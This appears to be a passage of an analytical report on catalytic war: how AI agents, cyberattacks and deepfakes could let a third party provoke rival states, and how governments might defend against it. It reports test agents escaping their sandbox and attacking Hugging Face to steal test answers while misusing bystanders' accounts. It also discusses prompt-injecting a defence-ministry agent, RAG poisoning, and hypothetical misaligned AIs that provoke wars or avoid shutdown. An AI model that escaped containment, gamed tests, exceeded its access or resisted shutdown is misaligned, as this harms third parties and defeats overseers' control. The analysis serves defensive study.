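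The evidence against Russia was genuine but misleading. Ukraine and Russia both used Soviet-designed missiles, so knowing that this one was "Russian-made" was not enough to tell who had launched it. Russia was also bombarding Ukraine that afternoon, which made it the obvious suspect before anyone had examined the fragments. Zelensky's government stood to gain from deeper NATO involvement, much like Kahn's desperate country, but there is no evidence that Ukraine aimed the missile at Poland.

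The allies risked almost nothing by waiting. One missile on a grain facility did not look like the start of an invasion, no more missiles followed, and the alliance's nuclear forces were in no danger. Even if the allies had been almost certain that Russia was responsible, they would have had good reason to wait until morning. They would also have had to consider that a Russian missile might have gone off course by accident. The allies had good technical evidence because they were monitoring the area closely with aircraft and radar and could check the missile's trajectory. They would not have had a trajectory to check if the explosion had come from a bomb in a lorry.

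The allies needed about twenty hours to reach a public explanation, but the claim of a Russian strike had spread around the world within four. Schelling's government, with its bombers on the ground and only a few minutes' warning, would have had to decide whether to retaliate before even the first wrong report arrived.

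## How AI agents could stage a provocation

So far, people have had to stage provocations themselves. The raid on Kassa required three aircrews, and Olympic Destroyer required programmers who could forge an obscure part of a file format. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps with little human direction. If the provocation is a cyberattack, an agent could do much of this work.

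Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge it likely that AI agents and AI help with planning will lead to more attempts at catastrophic terrorism, and that more of the attempts will succeed. They are less sure that the attacks will become more severe, because physical obstacles remain. An AI agent could not carry a bomb into a harbour, for example. They don't estimate how large these changes would be, and they assume that terrorist groups will have access to capable AI.

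### Skill and staff

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far AI models can get through a simulated company network on their own. One exercise, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps that lead from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The American company Anthropic announced its model Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to finish the exercise, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

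A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first exercise in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It was also the first model to complete a second exercise, which involves industrial equipment, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first exercise in three of ten attempts. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models beat that trend.

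The exercises are easier than a real attack, though. They begin after the attacker has got into the network, no defenders fight back, and models aren't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. A provocateur attacking a rival's air-defence network would have to break in, deal with active defenders and avoid setting off alarms.

Agents make the most difference to people who have a motive but lack the skill. Lohn notes that terrorists can be relatively well funded but have historically had little technical ability. An isolated sect with money could now rent or download agents that supply some of the expertise it could never recruit. A state with its own hackers gains less skill, but it could run more operations with the same staff.

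### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company had working defences, and nobody had told the agents to attack it. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could exploit software flaws, and had turned off some of their safeguards for the test. The agents escaped their closed test environment and went looking for the test answers at Hugging Face.

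OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test, so it was not a provocation. METR, a research institute that reviewed the incident, found that roughly 700 agents took part and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The incident matters for catalytic war because of how long it took to find out whose agents they were.

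| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | OpenAI's agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 | The agents compromise part of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack |
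| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

These dates come from OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face on 16 July. Whichever date is right, OpenAI did not know it had caused the damage to Hugging Face when it asked the company about it.

Hugging Face accused nobody in the meantime. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, that the company did not know which model the attacker had used, and that it had reported the incident to law enforcement. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Its AI Models Were Behind Autonomous Cyberattack On Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, suspected a frontier lab, one of the few companies that build the most advanced models, because the agent was so sophisticated.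 If that account is accurate, he was right that the attack came from a frontier lab.

Hugging Face seems to have been wrong about the motive. It told Fortune (2026) that it had probably caught the attack "before the initiating humans were put in the loop". Humans had started the test, but none was waiting to take over an attack on Hugging Face. The victim of a skilful intrusion will naturally assume that somebody intended it.

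The two companies made the connection by talking to each other. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left behind and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials because its attacker had stolen them, and its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had part of the evidence, much as two victims of a double-sided provocation would.

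Establishing the link took seven days from the end of the break-in, and OpenAI had missed earlier chances. A monitoring tool flagged the agents on 27 June, but on-call staff traced the alarm to the test and advised that there was no need to stop. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the attack only after someone notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

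Tracing a provocation could take longer, because OpenAI was willing to investigate itself and admit what it found, and a provocateur probably would not be. It could also be faster, because a government that feared war would put far more people on the case than Hugging Face could.

In another case, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government in September. Australia is an American ally with little reason to think the United States would attack it. If the agents had entered a Chinese military network instead, Beijing might have had evidence of an intrusion from an American company's servers for months before OpenAI explained it. Chinese officials could then have taken a truthful explanation that a test had gone wrong for a cover story.

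### Many attempts at once

Most of what the agents tried at Hugging Face failed. The company counted about 17,600 actions, according to Fortune (2026), and said that agents let an attacker test many more paths and replace failed ones much faster. Human hackers also make many failed attempts, but they get tired and have to be paid.

Agents cost very little to run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a long run of its network exercises at about $85 with two of Anthropic's older models, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. At that price, a thousand runs would cost about $1,200. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) makes the general point, in a discussion of scientific research, that using agents can make sense even if each try has only a tiny fraction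 of a good human team's chance of success.

For a provocateur, however, each try is also a chance to get caught. Suppose, with invented figures, that each attempted break-in has a 5 percent chance of working and a separate 1 percent chance of leaving evidence that identifies the provocateur. The chance that at least one of n attempts works and none of them gives the provocateur away is

0.99ⁿ × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

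| Number of attempts | At least one works | At least one identifies the provocateur | One works and none identifies the provocateur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 35 | 83% | 30% | 59% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 36% |
| 300 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 5% |

On these figures, a provocateur that wants to stay hidden does best with about 35 attempts, however cheap the agents are. The real figures could be better or worse for it. If all the attempts use the same rented servers, a single trace may expose them all. But a provocateur that doesn't fear punishment, or needs its disguise to last only a day, can use far more.

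It could also make one attempt at a time and stop after the first success, which would leave fewer traces. But the best moment for a provocation is a crisis, which may be over in a week. States can prepare by breaking into important networks years ahead, but smaller groups seldom have that patience. At Hugging Face, the agents went from their first foothold to administrator control in under 13 hours, according to Willison. Sources told Bloomberg that a human hacker would have needed weeks for the whole attack. Agents could therefore let an unprepared group exploit a crisis that had already begun.

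### Fewer witnesses and missing logs

Lieber and Press found that governments often solve terrorist attacks through informants, intercepted calls and tips from allies. All of these depend on people. In a plot that needs ten hackers, any of them might talk, boast or use the wrong telephone, but one person using AI agents has nobody to recruit and little to discuss. Kempkey and colleagues similarly argue that AI can give someone planning an attack the adaptable guidance of a human adviser while preserving the secrecy of working alone.

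The attacker still needs an AI model. Most of the strongest models run on their developers' computers, so the developers can see what their customers ask for. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a group had used its Claude models to try to spy on about thirty organisations, and that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. It said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic had noticed the campaign in mid-September and spent about ten days working out its extent.

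Anthropic based its conclusion largely on what it could see on its own service, including the group's accounts and instructions. It published little that outsiders could check, and someone who wanted to frame China could open accounts that looked Chinese. Even so, few investigators of a cyberattack get to read the attacker's instructions. Those instructions might show that the attacker wanted two countries to blame each other, which would be hard to learn from damaged computers.

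The developer of an open-weight model has no such record, because anyone can download the model's files, remove its safeguards and run it on private machines. AISI points out that the developer then permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Hugging Face could not tell at first whether its attacker was using an open-weight model or had got round the safeguards on a hosted one. Some company probably had the logs if the model was hosted, but if it was open-weight, the only complete record might be on the attacker's own computers.

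In July 2026, AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models from February 2026. On longer network exercises, it matched a model from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on short tasks and did worse on the 32-step network exercise.

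These models could not take over the whole simulated network. GLM-5.2 kept up with the stronger closed model until step 11, then stalled. If the gap stayed the same, an open-weight equal of the first Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November 2026, but AISI does not assume that open-weight models will repeat that jump. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, found that Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, performed significantly below the newest closed models.

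The gap also affects what investigators can infer from an attacker's skill. Delangue could suspect a frontier lab because few others had agents that good. Governments have long used similar reasoning to conclude that a very sophisticated attack must be the work of a state.

Suppose that A's analysts at first consider B and some third party equally likely to have carried out an attack. The attack turns out to be very sophisticated. B's hackers could certainly have done it, but only one in ten of the possible third parties could. The odds that B is guilty rise to 10 to 1, or 91 percent. If downloadable agents later allow eight in ten third parties to do the same thing, the odds are only 1.25 to 1, or 56 percent. (These figures are invented too.)

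The spread of agents should therefore make A less certain of B's guilt, which is bad for a provocateur. But A's analysts may be slow to notice the change. A provocateur would have its best chance when third parties already had such agents but governments still believed that only a state could carry out the attack.

### Other people's agents

The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's accounts and programs without their knowledge. They stored material for the attack in a customer's account at a company that OpenAI calls only Organization 1, and they launched part of the attack from someone else's program running on the cloud service Modal. An investigator who traced the attack back one step would have reached an innocent bystander. Human hackers do this too, but agents can search for suitable bystanders quickly.

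A provocateur could also have someone else's agent carry out the attack. Agents read web pages, messages and files as they work, and they sometimes treat what they read as instructions. OpenAI lists messages between agents among the causes of the July attack, because those messages led other agents to depart from their goals. Nobody outside OpenAI had planted the messages, but an outsider who could get an agent to read their text might have a similar effect.

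Suppose C misleads an AI agent belonging to B's defence ministry into disabling one of A's satellite networks. The attack would come from B's software, on B's servers, using B's accounts. Turla's operators borrowed Iranian tools but had to run the operation themselves, whereas here B's own system would do the damage. B's investigators might at first conclude that one of their colleagues had ordered the attack.

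B could try to clear itself by showing A what the agent had read just before the attack. That would mean opening a military system to an enemy during a crisis, and A might suspect that B had edited the record. A could also hold B responsible for giving an agent so much power.

C would need to find an agent with access to something important and make it take a long series of harmful steps without anyone stopping it. Armed forces that keep their agents away from weapons and sensitive networks would make this very hard. A shipping company's agent might be easier to mislead, but the victim would be less likely to believe that a hostile government was behind its actions.

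### Could an AI system be the provocateur?

If agents can attack a company without orders, an AI system might in principle provoke a war without a human behind it. Observers disagree about how independent the July agents were. The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) quotes Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, who stressed that people had decided to turn off the safeguards and that the system had followed its instructions. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, said the system had carried out the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell". The technology newsletter Platformer argues that AI companies are responsible for what their models do but do not fully control them.

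Both views can be true, but neither settles whether an AI system could be a provocateur. Catalytic war, by definition, requires a third actor that intends the rivals to fight. An AI system could meet this condition without consciousness or hatred if it chose an action because it predicted that the action would make them fight. The July agents did not meet it, because they were looking for test answers. If their search had led them into a military network and started a war, the war would have been an accident, like Kahn's stray submarine launch.

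A badly chosen goal could lead an AI agent to intend a provocation. Suppose a trading firm tells an agent to make as much money as possible from oil futures. A naval clash in the Persian Gulf would raise the price of oil, so an agent that was good at getting round restrictions might try to cause one. OpenAI's agents took a much less dangerous shortcut when they tried to steal the answers to a test instead of solving it. The firm's managers, who are the agent's principals, would not have wanted a war or known that their agent was trying to start one.

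The more dramatic possibility is that a misaligned system (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) could set governments against each other so that they cannot act against it. In the film *Terminator 2* (1991), a military computer fires American missiles at Russia because the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies in the United States.

Generous and colleagues, who work at or with Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, argue that a powerful AI outside human control would be a new kind of threat. They say threats of retaliation might not deter it because it might not weigh consequences as people do. They also warn that AI could make it impossible to identify an attacker with confidence. But they treat these as separate problems and do not argue that such an AI would frame one state for an attack on another.

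Kempkey and colleagues suggest what a misaligned system might gain from a war. They argue that conflicts outside the great powers could push governments to deploy AI they cannot reliably control, give it more authority, and overlook signs that something is wrong. They call this the most speculative part of their argument. Their argument concerns how wars affect the risks from AI, so applying it to provocation requires the further assumption that a system would recognise the advantage and act on it.

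If nobody can punish an AI system, it only has to weigh what it would gain and lose from the war itself. It could still lose a great deal, because it runs on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and people to replace broken parts, and a nuclear war would destroy much of this.

It may also be possible to punish an AI system. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack and had begun to lock its files away. A system that had to keep running to achieve its aims would have good reason to avoid being shut down. If two rival governments discovered that an AI system had tried to make them fight, they would have a strong reason to cooperate against it.

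### Records, defenders and missing knowledge

Agents can leave far more evidence than a human hacker does. They work by issuing commands, and many also write down plans and pass messages. OpenAI could reconstruct weeks of its agents' activity in detail. A provocateur can erase the records on its own computers but not those the victim keeps.

Defenders can use AI to read those records. Hugging Face had to examine more than 17,000 logged events, some of them decoys. Its analysts first tried commercial models, but safeguards blocked the attacker's commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from a criminal. The analysts then ran GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that AISI rated most capable of cyberattacks, on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days.

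The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds that the attack's speed and autonomy were new but its individual moves were not. So familiar precautions, such as isolating risky programs and protecting passwords, would still help. Lohn collected 44 ways AI might change cyber conflict and found no single answer to whether AI would favour attackers or defenders overall.

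AI helped Hugging Face work out what had happened more than it helped identify who was responsible. When the company published an account of the attack three days after it ended, it still did not know whose agents had carried it out. It learned that from OpenAI. If a hostile third party had been responsible, Hugging Face might have quickly worked out what happened without learning who did it.

A convincing false flag is harder for agents than a break-in. An agent can read every public report on B's hackers, but A's intelligence services may know unpublished details about them that the agent has never seen and so cannot copy. The agent could try to steal those details, as Turla stole from the Iranian group, but that would require another operation that might go wrong.

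An anonymous attack requires none of this knowledge. If a provocateur's agents could break into a network but could not imitate anyone, its best option would be to wait for a crisis and attack without planting false evidence, since the victim would suspect its rival anyway.

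## Synthetic media and forged evidence

A provocateur may not have to attack anyone if it can use false evidence to convince one rival that the other is about to strike. AI has made some kinds of false evidence easy to produce. Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text made or altered with AI to look like a genuine record. Deepfakes, which imitate a real person's face or voice, are the best-known kind.

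A forged warning, such as a fake video of enemy generals, leaves no wreckage or malicious code for investigators to examine. But it puts less pressure on a government to respond than the loss of a naval base would, because no one has died and nothing has been lost yet. The provocateur therefore has to frighten the government into striking first.

### Johnson's argument and his three scenarios

False information is central to Johnson's 2021 case for reviving the idea of catalytic war. His Modern War Institute article names three features of the digital age that make nuclear crises harder to manage: the volume and complexity of the information that reaches commanders, the growing automation of the systems that warn of attacks and carry orders, and disinformation. Each can make the others worse. Officials with too much information fall back on quick, intuitive judgments and may trust a machine's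 output too much, a tendency known as automation bias. Johnson also cites research suggesting that people believe a fake mainly because it fits what they already think. A forgery can therefore succeed even if it is easy to disprove, much as thin evidence was enough for Hungary's leaders after the raid on Kassa.

Johnson returned to the subject in his 2023 book *AI and the Bomb*. *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review of the book in Arms Control Today, points out that AI could increase the number of potential provocateurs even if no more countries acquired nuclear weapons.

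In the first of three fictional scenarios in the Modern War Institute article, a third party, C, carries out a cyber operation against two rivals, A and B, and each blames the other. A strikes first because it believes B is about to attack, and B sees the strike as unprovoked aggression.

In the second scenario, C waits for a tense period and floods social media and open-source platforms with fake satellite images and location data that seem to show B's mobile missile launchers moving suspiciously. A cannot tell whether the material is genuine, but its commanders press for action and it launches a preemptive strike.

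In the third, C hires hackers to release a deepfake of B's senior commanders plotting to attack A, and to leak it into the AI tools that A's intelligence services use. A attacks, and B retaliates quickly because it fears losing its leadership.

| Scenario | What must go right for the provocateur | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| False flag against both states | C deceives both countries without leaving a trace, and at least one of them expects an attack so soon that it strikes first | The rivals compare evidence, investigators find a clue that doesn't fit, or the damage is too slight to suggest a coming war |
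| Invented missile movements | The images match the terrain, the weather and the real launchers, and A cannot check them in time | A's satellites find the launchers at their base, software exposes the images, or B reassures A privately |
| Deepfake of commanders | The faces, voices and military language are convincing, the leak has a believable origin, and no other intelligence contradicts it | Analysts ask who filmed the meeting, a commander was provably elsewhere, or one of the hired hackers talks |

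Johnson acknowledges that software might expose the false images and that the accused state might reassure its rival. He adds that a fake is extremely difficult for people or machines to contain once it has gone viral.

Another problem with the missile scenario is that a preemptive strike works only if it hits the launchers, and fake images give the wrong locations. A's planners would need to find the real launchers before firing, and might then see them still at their base. C would do better to forge evidence of something A could not easily photograph, such as an order to attack.

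A deepfake of a secret meeting is evidence of that kind. Senior officers also appear in plenty of public footage, so C could copy their faces and voices. But a video of generals plotting a nuclear attack would be extraordinary, and intelligence services normally want to know how they got such evidence.

All three scenarios end with a government striking first on doubtful evidence. Johnson attributes this to stress, pressure from commanders and the fear of losing the advantage of striking first. His explanation is believable for a country whose forces are vulnerable to a first strike, but much less so for one whose forces could survive it.

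### Routes to a decision

The most obvious way to provoke conflict with forged media is to deceive the public. Leaders who know that a video is fake may still face crowds who believe it and want revenge. Several forgeries can also seem to confirm one another. In a 2014 hoax, residents of a Louisiana parish received a text message warning of toxic fumes from a chemical factory explosion that had not happened. Fake news outlets repeated the story, and a YouTube video showed a supposed Islamic State fighter beside looping footage of an explosion.

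The false report of an Israeli nuclear threat in 2016 reached Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, directly. It was an ordinary written article that carelessly identified Israel's defence minister as a man who had left that office months earlier. Asif's angry reply on Twitter shows that a poor forgery can fool a senior official, but a threatening tweet is a much less serious step than an order to prepare missiles.

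Deepfakes have since appeared in several wars. In March 2022, hackers put a video on a Ukrainian television channel's website in which President Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. The fake was crude, Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that one might appear, and Zelensky quickly released a video of his own. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a better deepfake showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft. Some Indian news outlets repeated it before fact-checkers exposed it. GovConWire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* reports that Iran has used AI-generated content to spread false stories, with help from Russia and China.

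These fakes were mostly propaganda for one side of a war that had already begun. They are evidence that forgeries can spread quickly and get past journalists, but not that a forgery can make a cautious government start a war.

A forgery could also reach a government through open-source analysts, who study public evidence such as commercial satellite images and ship-tracking data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Chinese firm, Jing'an, that claimed to have identified more than 100 American warships and recorded over 100,000 military movements within days by cross-checking ship and flight data. Such firms may be useful to a government with few satellites, but they may also pass on a provocateur's fabrications if their data are false.

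In June 2021, someone faked public ship-tracking data to show a British destroyer, HMS Defender, and a Dutch frigate sailing towards the Russian naval base at Sevastopol in Crimea. Live webcams showed that both ships were still in port in Odesa. Analysts would not have had this independent check for ships at sea. A few days later, HMS Defender did sail close to Crimea, and Russia said its forces had fired warning shots. False tracks would have been harder to dismiss that day, because the ship really was near Crimea.

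Forgers can also approach an official in private. In September 2024, Senator Ben Cardin, then chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin became suspicious when the caller asked politically loaded questions, such as whether the senator supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. The hoax caller who alarmed Pakistan's president in 2008 used only a telephone and his own voice. A fake video call looks more convincing than that, but the caller still has to know what the real person would say.

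Intelligence systems are a less visible route. C could break into A's databases, or it could leave a forged document on one of B's computers and wait for A's spies to steal it. A's analysts might trust the document more because B seemed to be hiding it. They also have little time for each item. According to Johnson, the US Navy has reported being overwhelmed by data from its existing systems. AI tools that sort and summarise the data are an attractive solution, but a summary can hide how weak the original evidence was.

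### The report on the Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an AI-assisted intelligence report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN). The report, which had circulated across the US military, claimed that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

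Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which summarises the CNN story, reports that an analyst at a special operations command used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion about what was on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Four sources told CNN that the military moved towards intercepting the ship, and two said that armed personnel were preparing to board while aircraft were already in the air.

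Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely and found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The military then called off the boarding.

Nobody had planted the error, so this was a false alarm and not an attempt at catalytic war. The danger is also hard to judge. The report "almost started a war" in the opinion of one anonymous source who spoke to CNN, but the Pentagon did not comment. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes a serious diplomatic incident as almost certain if the boarding had gone ahead, and a broader conflict as possible only in the wrong circumstances. An armed search of a merchant ship would have angered China, but it would also have revealed that there were no nuclear components.

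The episode is more useful as evidence of how the military checks intelligence. Someone caught the mistake, so commanders were not simply obeying a chatbot. But the closer look came only after forces had begun to move, and CNN's sources said the military had no common standard for finding AI errors. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that military decision-makers are used to treating documents in the standard format as reliable. The analyst used AI to produce that format, which made a chatbot's guess look like finished intelligence. A label disclosing the use of AI might have prompted the closer look sooner.

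Similar errors had appeared elsewhere in American intelligence, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. Some officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI was pressuring analysts to produce reports faster. An analyst under that pressure may not check a chatbot's answer against its source documents.

A deliberate forgery could be harder to catch. As far as the published accounts show, the ship's manifest was genuine and the chatbot misread it, so anyone who checked the original could find the error. If a provocateur had altered the manifest itself, the chatbot might have summarised it correctly, and the report would have matched its source. Officials would then have needed independent evidence about the cargo, such as a record from the port where the ship was loaded.

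### How well people and software spot fakes

Most people are poor at recognising deepfakes. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) combined the results of 56 papers, with more than 86,000 participants in total. Overall accuracy was about 56 percent, which was not significantly better than guessing. Accuracy was 62 percent for audio, 57 percent for video and 53 percent for images, but the estimates were uncertain enough that these differences may mean little.

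Detection software does well on the fakes that its designers expect. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested it on less familiar images, audio and video that had circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure, the performance of leading open-source detectors fell by roughly half compared with earlier tests. Commercial detectors did better but did not match forensic analysts. Both AI generators and detectors have improved since then, so the exact figures are dated, but they still suggest that a government should not rely on a detector that was not trained on the newest kind of fake.

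Even a good detector would raise many false alarms during a crisis, because most of what it examined would be genuine. Suppose analysts receive 10,000 videos, 100 of them forged. A detector that catches 90 percent of forgeries and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine videos would flag 90 forgeries and 495 genuine videos. Fewer than one in six of the flagged videos would be fake, and ten forgeries would be missed. Experts could examine the flagged videos more carefully, but that would take time.

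These tests probably understate how well an intelligence service can detect forgeries. Participants usually judge a clip by its appearance alone, with no information about its history. Intelligence analysts can also investigate where the file came from, compare it with other images of the same place, and find out where the people in it were that day. To deceive them, a forger has to invent a plausible history for the video as well as make it look real.

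### AI advisers under pressure

A government might also ask an AI system what to do. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that language models playing the leaders of imaginary countries tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly, but those models are now obsolete.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 simulated nuclear crises between newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model surrendered. OpenAI's model was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline, which is the kind of time pressure a provocateur would want to create.

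The models knew or could guess that no real city was at stake, and the design of a game can encourage escalation. The models also made the decisions themselves, whereas an adviser has to convince a human leader. American players in human wargames have shown more restraint. Payne's result is a good reason not to let such models make decisions, but it doesn't show how often a president with an AI adviser would use nuclear weapons.

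Another experiment bears more directly on planted evidence. Many AI systems search a collection of documents before they answer a question. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou et al., 2025) tested whether adding false texts to such a collection could control the answers. Five false texts for each targeted question produced the intended answer about 90 percent of the time, even in a collection of millions of documents.

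A provocateur would find this harder against a government, because it would have to guess what analysts would ask and get its texts into a collection they used. A closed archive of secret documents would be difficult to reach, but the chatbot in the Chinese ship case also drew on public information. Combining the two kinds of source adds to the risk, because a reader may assume that secret intelligence supports a conclusion that came from a website. An AI adviser could help if instructed to list the sources for each claim and look for contradictions between them. Neither experiment tested whether such an adviser would recognise a forged warning during a crisis.

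### What governments can see for themselves

Johnson's scenarios are least convincing when a government strikes another nuclear power because of something it found online. Nuclear powers have radar, satellites, intercepts and spies, so they do not normally learn about missile launches from social media. They also know that enemies lie. A viral video of a mushroom cloud over a city would be easy to disprove, because officials there could see that no explosion had happened.

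But these systems often produce ambiguous evidence. A satellite may photograph launchers leaving their base without revealing whether the crews are preparing to attack, hiding from an attack or taking part in an exercise. A forgery could then add to suspicions that already have some basis.

In an example with invented figures, A's analysts see a 5 percent chance that B is about to attack. They then receive a forged video, and they believe such a video would be ten times as likely to turn up if B were planning an attack as if it were not. How much the video matters depends on what A's own satellites show.

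| What A's satellites show | Chance of an attack without the video | Chance of an attack with the video |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers parked as usual (a twentieth as likely before an attack) | 0.3% | 3% |
| Nothing useful, because of cloud | 5% | 34% |
| Launchers leaving their base (four times as likely before an attack) | 17% | 68% |

If the satellites contradict the video, A can safely ignore it. If the satellites show launchers on the move, the video raises the estimate to 68 percent. That is above the 56 percent at which the victim with exposed forces would strike in the earlier calculation, but the victim with survivable forces would still wait. Analysts who thought that a forger was as likely to produce the video as a real leaker would give it no weight, so their estimate would remain at 17 percent.

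A's own warning systems can also be wrong. Johnson mentions that the United States took seriously a false report of an imminent Soviet attack at the height of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. A forgery that arrived during a technical false alarm could seem to confirm it, but a provocateur would need great luck, or access to the warning system, to time it correctly.

Widespread forgery also lets people dismiss genuine recordings as fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the liar's dividend, since it helps liars deny real evidence. In a catalytic war, the same doubt could hurt a government that was telling the truth. If B's president appeared on television to say that B had not attacked and was not going to, A's officials might wonder whether the broadcast was real, or whether the president was even alive.

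At the end of 2018, Gabon's government released a New Year address by President Ali Bongo, who was recovering abroad from a stroke. Opponents called the video a deepfake. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup, and their leader said that the address had strengthened doubts about Bongo's ability to govern. Forensic tests later found no sign of manipulation. The soldiers may have been more concerned about Bongo's health than about whether the video was real, but the video had not reassured people as intended.

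*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely called a real scandal misinformation won back some support when the evidence was written, but mostly failed to when it was on video. Convincing AI video was much rarer at the time, so people may have become more sceptical of video since. A provocateur could encourage that scepticism by releasing a clumsy fake denial in B's name and letting A expose it, in the hope that A would then distrust B's genuine denial.

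## Defences inside one state: waiting, checking and keeping evidence

A government can change how fast it reacts to an attack, how it tests claims about who was responsible, and which records it keeps, all without its rival's agreement. Most such measures make the government less likely to blame the wrong party or retaliate hastily. They discourage provocations only indirectly, because a third party has less reason to try one that will probably fail.

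| Defence | Premise it weakens | Main cost | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivable forces | Hasty retaliation | Billions of dollars and decades of work | In service in the larger nuclear powers |
| No launch on warning alone | Hasty retaliation | Possible loss of missiles in silos | Proposed; the United States keeps the option to launch |
| Reviews of nuclear command systems | Hasty retaliation | Money, and a secret list of weaknesses to protect | The United States finished one in 2024 |
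| Required confidence and a third-party test | Wrong blame | Delay | Partly in American intelligence standards, but not as a published rule for retaliation |
| A second kind of sensor | Wrong blame | Minutes of warning time | In use |
| Labels and human review for AI-written intelligence | Wrong blame | Slower reports | Proposed |
| Provenance records | Wrong blame | Widespread adoption, some loss of privacy | In use, but patchy |
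| Identifiers for AI agents | Wrong blame, and some attempts | Loss of privacy | Mostly proposed |
| Logs at AI companies | Wrong blame, and some attempts | Storage and loss of privacy | In use, largely on the companies' own terms |

### Forces and orders that allow delay

A state whose nuclear forces can survive an attack loses little by waiting, but such forces take a long time to build. Generous and colleagues note that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry American nuclear missiles until late in the century, formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. They fear that AI could help an enemy find weaknesses faster than the United States could fix them. If AI made submarines easy to find, for example, a government that relied on them would suddenly have much less time to think.

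The submarines also need to receive their orders. A government that expects to lose contact with them within the hour has the same reason to hurry as one that expects to lose its bombers. The US Navy has a fleet of aircraft, known as TACAMO, that can relay launch orders to submarines if other links fail. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the Pentagon requested $1.2 billion for fiscal year 2026 to modernise this system.

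Schelling warned that small budgets can mean "skimpy protection against malfunction, confusion, and mischief". He saw a conflict between having fewer weapons, to reduce accidents, and having forces secure enough that nobody needs to react in haste. The conflict is worst for a poor nuclear state, which may be able to afford a few missiles but not the submarines and communications that would let it wait.

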